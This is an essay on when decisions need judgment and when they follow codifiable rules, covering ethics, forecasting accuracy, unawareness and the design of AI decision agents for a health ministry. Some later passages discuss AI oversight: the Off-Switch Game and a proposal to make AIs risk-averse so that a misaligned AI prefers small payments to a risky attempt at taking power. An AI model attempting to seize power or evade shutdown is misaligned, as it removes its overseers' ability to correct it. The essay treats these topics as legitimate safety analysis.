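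In a better experiment, researchers would write full, non-evaluative descriptions of 200 pairs of lives and ask experienced people from several cultures to say, without conferring, which life in each pair went better. The researchers would then use half of the pairs to look for a rule that matches the answers, and test it on the other half. The rule would have to be short enough for a person to learn, since a long enough list of verdicts can match any set of answers.

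If a rule predicts the judges' answers about the new pairs, ranking these lives does not take judgment. If the judges say that neither life is better, and still say so after one life is slightly improved, that is some evidence of parity or incomparability. Judgment is the best explanation if the judges agree about the new pairs, no known rule predicts their answers, and they can persuade doubters by pointing to details in the descriptions. Even this would not be proof, because somebody might later find a rule, or the judges might share a prejudice.

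I expect judgment to do better in this experiment than in the choice between 10 billion people and 12 billion. By middle age, a thoughtful person has watched many lives, some going well and others badly, which is the kind of experience Hursthouse thinks moral knowledge requires. Nobody has learned to compare populations of billions by watching them, so if a minister told us she could just see that the larger one was better, we would have little reason to believe her. If the choice is still difficult after we have put a number on each life, that is more likely to be because we don't know the right rule, or because no complete ranking exists, than because the choice takes judgment.

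## Whether assigning probabilities also takes judgment

A minister with no rule for ranking populations may still know exactly which population each policy would produce. The donor with $3,000 doesn't know what her gift will lead to, so she has to form credences from evidence. If no stated rule can turn evidence into credences, she needs judgment to form them, even if it is not moral judgment. Until now we have treated a missing credence only as a gap in her knowledge.

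The full-information test can't show whether assigning credences takes judgment, because someone who has seen both futures doesn't need credences. We can adapt the test by giving the donor all the evidence that anyone has today and as much time as she wants to study it. If she could then work out her credences from a stated rule, assigning them is codifiable. For the hidden card, the rule is to divide the number of hearts in the pack by the number of cards.

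### Recognising good cases without a rule

Greaves relies on something like judgment when she defends the commuter's equal credences. She thinks we can recognise good cases for indifference reasoning, although we do not "(yet?)" know how to state the rule behind them. McDowell says much the same about kindness. But Greaves's question mark shows that she leaves open whether anyone will ever find the rule, while McDowell thinks that nobody will find one for ethics.

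In a footnote, Greaves mentions Roger White's suggestion that the principle of indifference may be true without restriction. On this view, the paradoxes arise because people are too quick to say that their evidence is symmetric. The rule would then have no exceptions, but we would still have to judge when evidence is symmetric. Like "do what is charitable", it would guide only people who already had some idea of how to apply its main term.

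Complex cluelessness also resembles McDowell's account of ethics, since Greaves says that the donor's reasons have "no canonical weighing-up operation", but here the resemblance is weaker. McDowell's virtuous person has no formula but sees what to do, whereas nobody claims to see how much weight the donor should give to Clough's worry about public healthcare. Lacking both a rule and an answer doesn't show that judgment could supply the answer. Complex cluelessness is therefore not by itself evidence that weighing reasons takes judgment, and we need a more general argument to show that it does.

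### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman provided one in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to an object if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before that date. Suppose the date is 1 January 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those miners first dig up in 2050 will be blue.

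Nobody expects emeralds first examined after 2050 to be blue, but it is hard to say which rule forbids us to expect this. Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. All the emeralds examined so far have been both green and grue, so the rule "if all the emeralds so far have had a feature, expect later ones to have it" supports predicting green and also supports predicting blue. We might exclude "grue" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2050 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date.

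This is close to Wittgenstein's problem about the pupil who writes 1,004 after 1,000. Goodman's solution was to rely on words such as "green", which people have often used in successful predictions and which he called "entrenched". Like McDowell, he appealed to what people have in fact done.

The example shows that a rule cannot pick out good predictions just by looking for patterns in the data. It does not show that we need a wise judge, because practically everyone agrees on what to predict about emeralds. The donor faces a harder version of the problem. In many countries where child deaths fell, the population grew rapidly for decades, and in many of those countries families then became smaller. Well-informed people disagree about which of these patterns to project into the 23rd century.

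### Kuhn on choosing between theories

Scientists seem to face a similar difficulty. In "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice" (1977), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought scientists could agree on this list and still rationally choose different theories. They might disagree about what counts as simple, or about whether accuracy matters more than scope.

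Kuhn's main example was the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the time, which relied on the earth being at the centre of the universe to explain why stones fall. It was simpler in outline, but it did not make planetary positions much easier to calculate. Kuhn concluded that the five criteria work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it.

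If Kuhn is right, weighing evidence has much in common with weighing moral considerations. But one weighting could still be correct even though scientists weigh the criteria differently. The astronomers, like the ministers who disagreed about populations, might have been looking for an unknown rule. Their disagreement also ended because Kepler's version made much better predictions, whereas the donor can't expect anything similar to settle whether her gift will improve the distant future.

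### How much a Bayesian can write down

Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, can reply that they have already codified much of this. Let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses and E some new evidence. Bayes' theorem says:

Cr(H₁ | E) / Cr(H₂ | E) = [Cr(H₁) / Cr(H₂)] × [Cr(E | H₁) / Cr(E | H₂)]

The first ratio on the right compares how confident we were in the two hypotheses before seeing the evidence. The second compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. A computer can multiply the two ratios.

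Suppose someone starts out 99 times as confident that all emeralds are green as that all emeralds are grue, and then examines a thousand green emeralds. These observations were certain under either hypothesis, so she remains 99 times as confident. Someone who started out 99 times as confident in the grue hypothesis would also remain so, and would go on expecting blue emeralds in 2050. The rule for revising beliefs therefore can't explain why we should expect green ones, because that depends entirely on the prior.

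Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. This removes the need for good judgment, since no coherent prior is better than any other, but it also means that a person who expects blue emeralds has made no mistake. The donor would get no help either, because any coherent set of numbers would be acceptable. She would have to decide how confident she was initially that foreign aid weakens public healthcare, and how likely the available evidence would be if it did and if it didn't.

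Objective Bayesians think that rules can also determine the prior. The best-known rule, from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is to choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy that fit what we know. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Suppose all we know about a die is that its average over many throws is 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The maximum entropy rule assigns probabilities of about 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35% to the numbers from one to six, which favours high numbers just enough to give the right average. Anyone with a computer could work these out, so this is an example of weighing evidence by a codified rule.

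But the rule needs a list of outcomes. The die's six faces provide one, but we can divide up the donor's possibilities in several ways, as with the colours of the book on the shelf, and each way leads to different probabilities. Someone has to choose the list before applying the rule, and nobody has a general rule for choosing it.

### Scoring forecasts

So part of assigning probabilities may be uncodifiable. Even if it is, people can check these judgments in a way that they cannot check moral ones, because a forecaster says how likely an event is and people can later see whether it happened.

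A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose in 1997 one person thought there was a 70% chance that North Korea would test a nuclear weapon within 25 years, and another thought the chance was 50%. North Korea tested one in 2006, so the first person scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. Without a test, the first would have scored 0.49 and the second still 0.25.

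Lower scores are better under the formula, and a person gets the best expected score by reporting her real credence. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.25 if she reports 0.9.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, used this method on forecasts of up to 25 years. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Some forecasters were specialists in the subject and others were not. They spent about a minute on each country.

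Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the proportion of cases in which change actually occurred. Nobody could have used the second rule at the time, because it relies on knowing the results. The average Brier scores were:

| | No change | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
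|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 10 and 25 years, specialists in nuclear weapons did better than both rules and the other forecasters. When they thought a country was more likely than not to acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't simply raising more alarms. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Scoring forecasts can therefore show whose judgment to trust on a particular subject, even if those people can't state a rule.

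However, the evidence is thin. Across both years, the answer was yes for only five of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons over 25 years, and those five concerned only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and from a calm period of history.

The study also suggests that good forecasting may be more codifiable than it looks. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might be enough to predict the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or help could persuade it to stop. A checklist like this might replace much of an expert's judgment about a new country, although somebody had to know which questions to include.

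### Forecasts about the distant future

We can't learn much about 300-year forecasts from a good record over 25 years. In the 1997 group, specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 11% to nuclear war within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. But for the next hundred years, the two averages were 40% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that because these averages are so close, knowing who forecast better doesn't help us estimate the longer risk.

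Even the specialists' better score may be partly luck, because we see only one run of history. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years would still have been 28%. If war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else, at 0.85 against 0.73. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions over thousands of days, but a century may contain only one rare catastrophe or none.

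Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that past long-range forecasts were often too vague to score, and that even for precise ones, the information needed to check them might no longer be available.

The donor's credence is also hard to test, because it concerns the difference her gift makes. Somebody could eventually count a country's population in 2300, but nobody could ever observe what it would have been without her gift. Over short periods, researchers can estimate the difference by comparing villages that received nets with similar villages that did not. They can't do this over centuries, because people move between villages, marry and trade until no village is unaffected.

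We can still check whether someone's long-range forecasts are consistent with one another. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% each year, independently of other years, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who accepts those assumptions but puts the risk over the century at 1% has made a mistake, and we can point it out without waiting to see what happens. But consistency rules out very few of the credences the donor could have. A credence of 0.45 that her gift will be good in the long run can be just as consistent as a credence of 0.55.

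### Whether moral judgment can be scored

We can check moral judgments for consistency in the same way. If the executor would take the watch from Tom but leave it with another dying man, we can ask her what the difference is. It is harder to score moral judgments against events. Suppose the friend who said "Yes, you should have" had also predicted that the widower would thank him within five years. We could score that prediction, but whether the widower thanked him wouldn't settle whether the remark was kind, because people are sometimes grateful for cruelty and resentful of kindness.

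We could instead score moral judgments by whether other experienced people agree with them, as in the proposed experiment with 200 pairs of lives. But those people might all share a prejudice. A forecaster can be right when every other forecaster is wrong, and the others will usually have to admit it once the event happens.

The contrast isn't complete, because people have to choose a scoring rule. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 10%. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at about 0.98 and 0.81. The logarithmic score for an event that happens is −ln *f*, where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave it. The first forecaster's score is about 4.6, twice as bad as the second's 2.3. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because society has a strong interest in not underestimating them. So our values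 can affect which forecaster we rank higher, but not whether the catastrophe happened.

Probability judgments about near events have an independent check that moral judgments lack. This advantage mostly disappears for the donor's credences about the 23rd century, because nobody can state a rule that settles them or point to a record showing that some people judge such things well.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

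So far we have assumed that the donor knows what the possibilities are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that besides being uncertain which future will happen, we cannot even conceive of many of the futures that matter. He calls this unawareness. Someone who paid for smallpox vaccinations in 1800 could have wondered whether a larger population would lead to famine, but it could not have occurred to her that it might hasten the invention of nuclear weapons. She therefore had no credence in that possibility, not even a low one.

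In a summary from June 2026, DiGiovanni sets out his argument in three premises:

1. To justify preferring one act for its impartial consequences, we must have reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If we understand the possible consequences too coarsely, we have no such reason.
3. We do understand them too coarsely, whichever acts we compare.

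He says that the conclusion leaves other reasons for acting untouched, including rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion.

Part of the difficulty is that the possibilities we do think of are very broad. "The population is larger in 2300" covers peaceful futures and terrible ones. "The die lands on six" also covers countless resting positions, but this doesn't matter when we bet on a die because we care only about the number on top. An impartial donor cares about everyone's welfare, which can differ enormously between two futures in the same category. To value the category, she would need to know how likely each kind of future within it is, and she lacks those probabilities, as in other cases of complex cluelessness.

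The possibilities that nobody has thought of are different. The donor could add an item called "something else" to her list and give it a credence of 0.1. Suppose the outcomes she has thought of have an average value, weighted by how likely they are, of 60 years of healthy life. If *V* is the value of "something else", the expected value of her gift is:

(0.9 × 60) + (0.1 × *V*) = 54 + 0.1*V*

The gift is worth making only if *V* is greater than −540. She gave "something else" a probability, but she has no idea what its value is, because she doesn't know what it contains. A rule for assigning priors won't help, since it can't assign a number to a possibility missing from its list.

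She may lack a concept, as the vaccinator of 1800 lacked the concept of a nuclear weapon. Once someone explains to the vaccinator that a single bomb will be able to destroy a city, she can count the deaths and the pain by the same rule as before. The executor faces a different kind of obstacle, the kind McDowell described, because she understands every word in the description of her brother's family and still has to judge what kindness requires.

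By the full-information test, then, unawareness is usually an epistemic obstacle, but a different one from a missing probability. Overcoming it takes discovery, since neither calculation nor moral experience would have told anyone in 1800 about nuclear weapons. There may be exceptions. If the future contains minds whose feelings are neither pleasures nor pains, the donor could have a complete description of that future and still not know whether those feelings are good, and she could not work it out from her rule.

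### Replies to the argument from unawareness

Greaves and William MacAskill think that unawareness is no deeper a challenge to expected value than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information and still have to make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least say which outcomes we are trading off. The calculation with *V* supports him, but it doesn't show that every choice of *V* would be unreasonable.

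One obvious choice is to treat genuine unknowns as having an expected value of zero. Arepo, a commenter on the essay competition's announcement, Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing* (2026), said he was happy to do this and to revise his estimate if he learned more. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so we can't assume that good and bad ones balance. For example, if seven of the last ten side effects researchers discovered in aid programmes were harmful, we would have some reason to expect the next to be harmful too.

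This is a good objection to assuming a perfect balance. But it also suggests that the past provides evidence about the unknown, in which case we are not completely clueless about it. DiGiovanni can answer that our discoveries are a biased sample, because we tend to notice possibilities that interest us. The donor would then have to decide, without a rule, how far to correct for the bias.

Arepo also questioned whether it matters that a precise credence is arbitrary. According to Tremlett and Aldred's page, he thinks every belief ultimately rests on something we can't justify further. DiGiovanni answered that picking one number over many others for no reason is a serious fault. Their disagreement depends on whether a trained sense of what is likely counts as a reason. It plausibly does for the specialists in nuclear weapons, because their forecasts have a track record.

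DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our intuitions about an act's consequences if we understand the mechanisms well and have consistently succeeded in similar cases, but he denies that either condition holds for the impartial good. Gregory Lewis replies that we can use our intuitions to decide which act to prefer even if they are only slightly better than chance. But the evidence that they are even that good comes from short-range forecasting, and DiGiovanni finds it unclear how much this evidence should count against the reasons to distrust them.

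Richard Ngo points out that people cope with unawareness in ordinary life. Someone deciding whether to take a new job hasn't imagined everything that might happen there, but she isn't clueless about the decision. DiGiovanni answers that our understanding is too coarse when a verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This seems to describe the donor's trouble correctly, but somebody still has to judge which ways of filling in the details are reasonable enough to count, and the verdict may depend on that judgment.

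Two of the competition's winning essays suggest ways to proceed. According to Aldred and Tremlett, Thornley recommends finding acts worth choosing by using the credences we would state if forced to name a number. The donor could name a number, but if nobody can check its accuracy, she has little reason to trust it. Vinding recommends research to refine our estimates, which at least suits the problem, since researchers sometimes discover possibilities missing from the list.

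Some of that research could test forecasting itself. DiGiovanni suggests comparing methods across fields where people have made such discoveries at different rates, to see which methods still work when surprises are common. The results could show which forecasters cope well with surprises over a few decades, but the evidence would come only from fields where someone eventually noticed what everyone had missed.

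## What each obstacle means for AI decision rules

Designers of AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, have to choose a decision method long before anyone finishes this research. Suppose a provincial health ministry lets an AI agent allocate the $10 million a year left after fixed costs. The ministry tells the agent to prevent as many deaths as possible and to treat patients decently.

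One of the agent's choices is whether to spend the money on indoor spraying against malaria or on a new malaria vaccine. Spraying will prevent 400 deaths. The vaccine will prevent 1,000 if its protection lasts and none if it fades, and nobody knows yet whether it will last.

In another case, a team of nurses visits 300 dying people in one district, and the ministry has promised these patients visits for as long as they live. The agent could move the team to a district where 400 dying people have nobody. Suppose the agent can predict exactly what would happen in both districts, including who would die alone.

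The full-information test shows that the malaria choice is difficult only because the ministry doesn't know whether the protection lasts. Once it knows, the rule "prevent more deaths" settles the choice. In the nursing choice, the ministry already has the facts, but nobody has a rule for how many more people must benefit before it is decent to break a promise to the dying. The designer could write a rule that helping 400 people always takes priority over helping 300, but that would replace the ministry's standard with a simpler one.

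Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write consequentialism in the notation of machine learning, which makes it easy to see what a designer has to supply. The best act is the one with the highest total of:

Σ γᵗ × E[v(sₜ₊₁)]

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state of the world one step after time *t*, v is its value, E is the average over the states that might follow the act, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Card and Smith observe that reasonable people can disagree about the values, the probabilities used in the average, and γ. Better forecasts improve only the probabilities, so the ministry would still have to choose γ on other grounds. With yearly discounting, a death prevented in 50 years counts for 0.22 of a death prevented today if γ is 0.97, and 0.61 if γ is 0.99.

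### If the obstacle is ignorance

For the malaria choice, the designer can write a rule now, such as funding whichever programme is expected to prevent more deaths, and improve its inputs later. If the vaccine has a 50% chance of lasting, it prevents 500 deaths in expectation and beats spraying. If a study lowers the chance to 30%, the figure falls to 300 and the agent switches to spraying under the same rule.

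The agent can also work out whether to wait for the study. If the study would show for certain whether the protection lasts, the ministry could then choose the better programme either way:

(½ × 1,000) + (½ × 400) = 700

This is 200 more than it can expect from buying the vaccine now, so waiting makes sense if the delay causes fewer than 200 deaths.

The evidence may support only a range of probabilities, say from 35% to 55%. The vaccine then prevents between 350 and 550 deaths in expectation, which is more than spraying prevents at the top of the range but fewer at the bottom. A designer can program a rule for imprecise credences, such as maximality, which permits either programme here. She can also have the agent report that the better choice depends on whether the chance is above 40%, so that the ministry knows what to investigate.

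### How far AI forecasts reach

An AI agent might itself supply better probabilities. Several companies now sell AI forecasting systems, and a founder of one said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers might use them to decide which medical treatments to fund.

The systems improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models could pass them by mid-2027. Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. According to Epoch AI, some of the test's questions come from prediction markets and a program generates the others from databases. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap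 on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress for the models. By July it had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The institute qualified that claim. It last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

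A live contest avoids this problem. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One season's ranking involves some luck, but together with the ForecastBench results it is strong evidence that the best systems are now roughly as good as the best people on questions of this sort.

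These questions resolve quickly. Every question in the September contest resolved by that month, and ForecastBench dates only from 2024, so nobody can have scored its forecasts over more than about two years. Hindustan Times mentions a 2015 study that found superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Forecasts of that range would be useful for next year's malaria season. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether good calibration on short-range, precise questions carries over to long-range, vaguer ones.

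The health ministry also needs conditional forecasts of how many people will die if it buys the vaccine and how many will die if it sprays. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts the author consulted thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

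An agent with a good conditional forecast may still misjudge what a decision would cause. Provinces that buy the vaccine may be richer than provinces that spray, so they would have fewer deaths anyway. The agent could correctly predict fewer deaths where governments buy the vaccine and still be wrong about what buying it would achieve here.

AI systems will give precise answers to much longer-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After about five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%. It made sensible points about the number of cold viruses and the cost of new air-cleaning equipment. It also noted that the country does not routinely count colds, so even in 2040 people may struggle to tell whether the forecast was right.

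Testing the agent on past budgets could be quicker, but the results may be misleading. The designer could give the agent the information available in 2015 and see whether it predicts what happened by 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* warns that such tests often leak information about the outcome. An agent that read about the 2025 results during training may appear to have predicted them.

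Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that people often use judgment when forecasting because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can look up the historical frequencies that a person would estimate by feel. To that extent, people rely on judgment because they lack time and information, both of which a designer can give an AI system.

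### Choosing an attitude to risk

A ministry that knows all the probabilities might still refuse to gamble. If the vaccine has a 50% chance of working, buying it prevents 100 more deaths in expectation than spraying, but has a 50% chance of preventing none. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that designers have to decide how their agents should treat such risks. They compare two bets on a fair coin, one that wins 10 or loses 1 and another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anybody would regard them as equivalent, even if the payoffs were measured in units of value instead of money.

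Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for choosing an agent's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies the attitude of its user, as a personal assistant might. The developers of an off-the-shelf tool fix or tightly limit its attitude. The health ministry is the user, but the patients bear the risk. If the agent copied the attitude of whichever official was in charge, a cautious minister's successor could change who received treatment without announcing a change of policy. An attitude set and published in advance seems better for spending public money.

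The designer can state such an attitude as a formula. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value resources *w* roughly according to:

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

The number α determines how quickly extra resources lose their value. If α is 0.01, $40 for certain has a utility of 0.33 and a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.32, so the AI takes the $40. Forethought's aim is safety, since an AI with goals its developers did not intend might prefer a fairly reliable small payment to a risky attempt at taking power.

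That proposal concerns what an AI would do with resources of its own, and the same curve would be a poor way to value patients' lives. If *w* is the number of deaths prevented and α is again 0.01, preventing 400 deaths has a utility of about 0.98, and preventing 1,000 has a utility of nearly 1. The agent would buy the vaccine only if its chance of working were above 98%. It would treat the lives of the last 600 people as if they hardly mattered, and those people could fairly object. So the designer should not assume that an attitude to risk that makes an AI safe is also right for deciding how it helps people.

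Current models already have attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, and raised the sure amount until the model preferred it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly went by expected value. They gave little weight to legal or moral details, except when investing pensions. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios. When choosing for a pension fund, it calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return but argued that retired teachers could not absorb a loss.

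Whether a ministry should want an agent that considers only the numbers depends on the choice. Such an agent is acceptable in the malaria choice if the ministry has settled on preventing the most deaths, but in the nursing choice it would ignore the promise.

Mikaelson and colleagues also found that frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5's discount for risk grew from about 10% on gambles worth $10 to 24% on gambles worth $10 million. A ministry that tested an agent on a small budget might therefore misjudge how it would handle a large one. The gambles were hypothetical and always had even odds, and the researchers warn that the results may not predict what agents do in practice.

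Results from other experiments are more mixed. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models with 100 people on tasks that include assigning emergency patients a level of urgency. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in an investment task, but that the models' preferences shifted with the wording of the experiment. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model already treats risk the way she has decided it should. Further training could give it that attitude, but she has to do the training and test the result.

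### If the obstacle is a need for judgment

Better forecasts will not help with the nursing choice, because the agent can already predict everything that matters. The choice requires judgment, which the designer could get by giving the agent examples, training a separate model to act as a judge, or sending the case to a person.

Suppose the ministry asks experienced nurses to decide 500 past cases about moving or ending care, and to write down their reasons. The designer trains a judge on 400 of these cases and tests it on the other 100. If the judge matches the nurses' decisions about as often as they match one another's, it has learned something that nobody had to state as a rule. It will also have learned any prejudice the nurses share, such as favouring patients who complain.

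An instruction such as "treat patients decently" leaves a great deal open if it comes without examples. Mikaelson and colleagues compared scenarios in which a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, with scenarios in which it only meant less of something, such as revenue. Rewording the first group hardly changed the point at which models took the sure amount over the gamble. In three cases from the second group, rewording moved that point by 0.15 to 0.24 on a scale standardised across gambles. The researchers tentatively suggest that when nothing in the prompt shows whether to maximise or hold back, a model decides afresh each time, and small changes in wording can change its decision.

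The designer could make the agent more consistent by adding the rule "never withdraw visits that the ministry has promised". But then the agent would leave the nurses where they are even if an earthquake had injured thousands of people in the other district. A consistent answer shows that the agent is following some procedure, but the ministry still has to ask whether the procedure is a good one.

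### When it pays to ask a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) provides a way to calculate when it is worthwhile for a robot to ask a person before acting. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an act and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth zero. The paper shows that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse on average by asking, and does better if it thinks the act could turn out either good or bad for her.

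Applying the game to the difference between ignorance and a need for judgment is this report's own step. Suppose moving the nurses is worth 10 units if it is decent and −8 if it amounts to abandoning people. The agent has all the facts but can't tell which description fits, so it gives each a probability of ½. A senior nurse can tell, and will approve the move only if it is decent.

| Who decides | If moving them is right | If moving them is wrong | Average |
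|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| A person who can tell | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| A person equally unsure, who goes by the average | 10 | −8 | 1 |

Asking the senior nurse gains 4 units on average, because she prevents a loss of 8 half the time. Someone as unsure as the agent would also see that the average is positive and approve the move, so asking that person gains nothing.

Real reviewers are right some of the time. If a reviewer recognises both good and bad moves with probability *q*, the average value of asking is:

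(½ × *q* × 10) + (½ × (1 − *q*) × −8) = 9*q* − 4

Asking is worth more than 1 only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 56%. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes asking worth 4.1. One who tosses a coin makes it worth 0.5, which is less than the agent would achieve alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

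Now suppose the same 10 and −8 are the possible effects of a family clinic on the population of the 23rd century. The average is 1 only if the two outcomes are equally likely. If the probability of the good one could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the average runs from −0.8 to 2.8. The agent can ask a nurse, a minister or a panel of superforecasters, but if they are all clueless too, asking takes up their time without narrowing the range.

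The ministry may still want a person to sign the decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry about "responsibility gaps", in which an AI causes harm and nobody can be held accountable. If a person signs, the public can question them, though the signature does not make the forecast more accurate.

Even if an agent does better by asking a person, the case may not need judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person may know a fact that the robot lacks. If a doctor knows the vaccine's unpublished trial results, the agent should ask her about malaria too. Once she shares the results, the agent can apply the rule itself next time, but the senior nurse has no comparable fact to share.

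A reviewer with good judgment may also have no single answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, extend the game to people who have several utility functions and therefore find some options incomparable. In one of their models, a person keeps every option that no alternative beats on all of these functions. If the senior nurse ranks the districts one way when she thinks about the promise and the other way when she thinks about numbers, she keeps both options. By asking her, the agent can rule out worse plans, such as dividing the team so thinly that neither district gets proper care, but it still won't know where to send the nurses.

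### Rules and judgment in two published documents

AI companies face the designer's problem on a larger scale, because they can't foresee most of the tasks people will give their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But they fail in cases their writers did not anticipate. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from following a rule where the rule does no good. A model that always recommends professional help, even when that won't benefit the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

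Anthropic absolutely prohibits Claude from a few actions, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, because it thinks predictability matters more than flexibility where a mistake could be catastrophic. Claude can always obey all the prohibitions at once by declining to act. They apply only in flagrant cases, so Claude still needs judgment to recognise one. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, since training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

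The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Rules that neither the companies building on OpenAI's models nor their users can override come first, followed by instructions from those companies, instructions from users, and defaults that context can change. OpenAI says it writes detailed instructions because broad goals such as being helpful and avoiding harm do not settle what to do when they conflict. It says it keeps the top-level rules few so that people are free to use the models as they wish.

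OpenAI's Model Spec also leaves room for judgment. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and it illustrates many principles with examples of good and bad replies. The designer of the budget agent could use such examples too. Anthropic hopes that a model's own good values will fill the gaps between rules, while OpenAI mainly wants the model to work out what the people with authority intend. OpenAI tells its models not to set out to benefit humanity on their own initiative.

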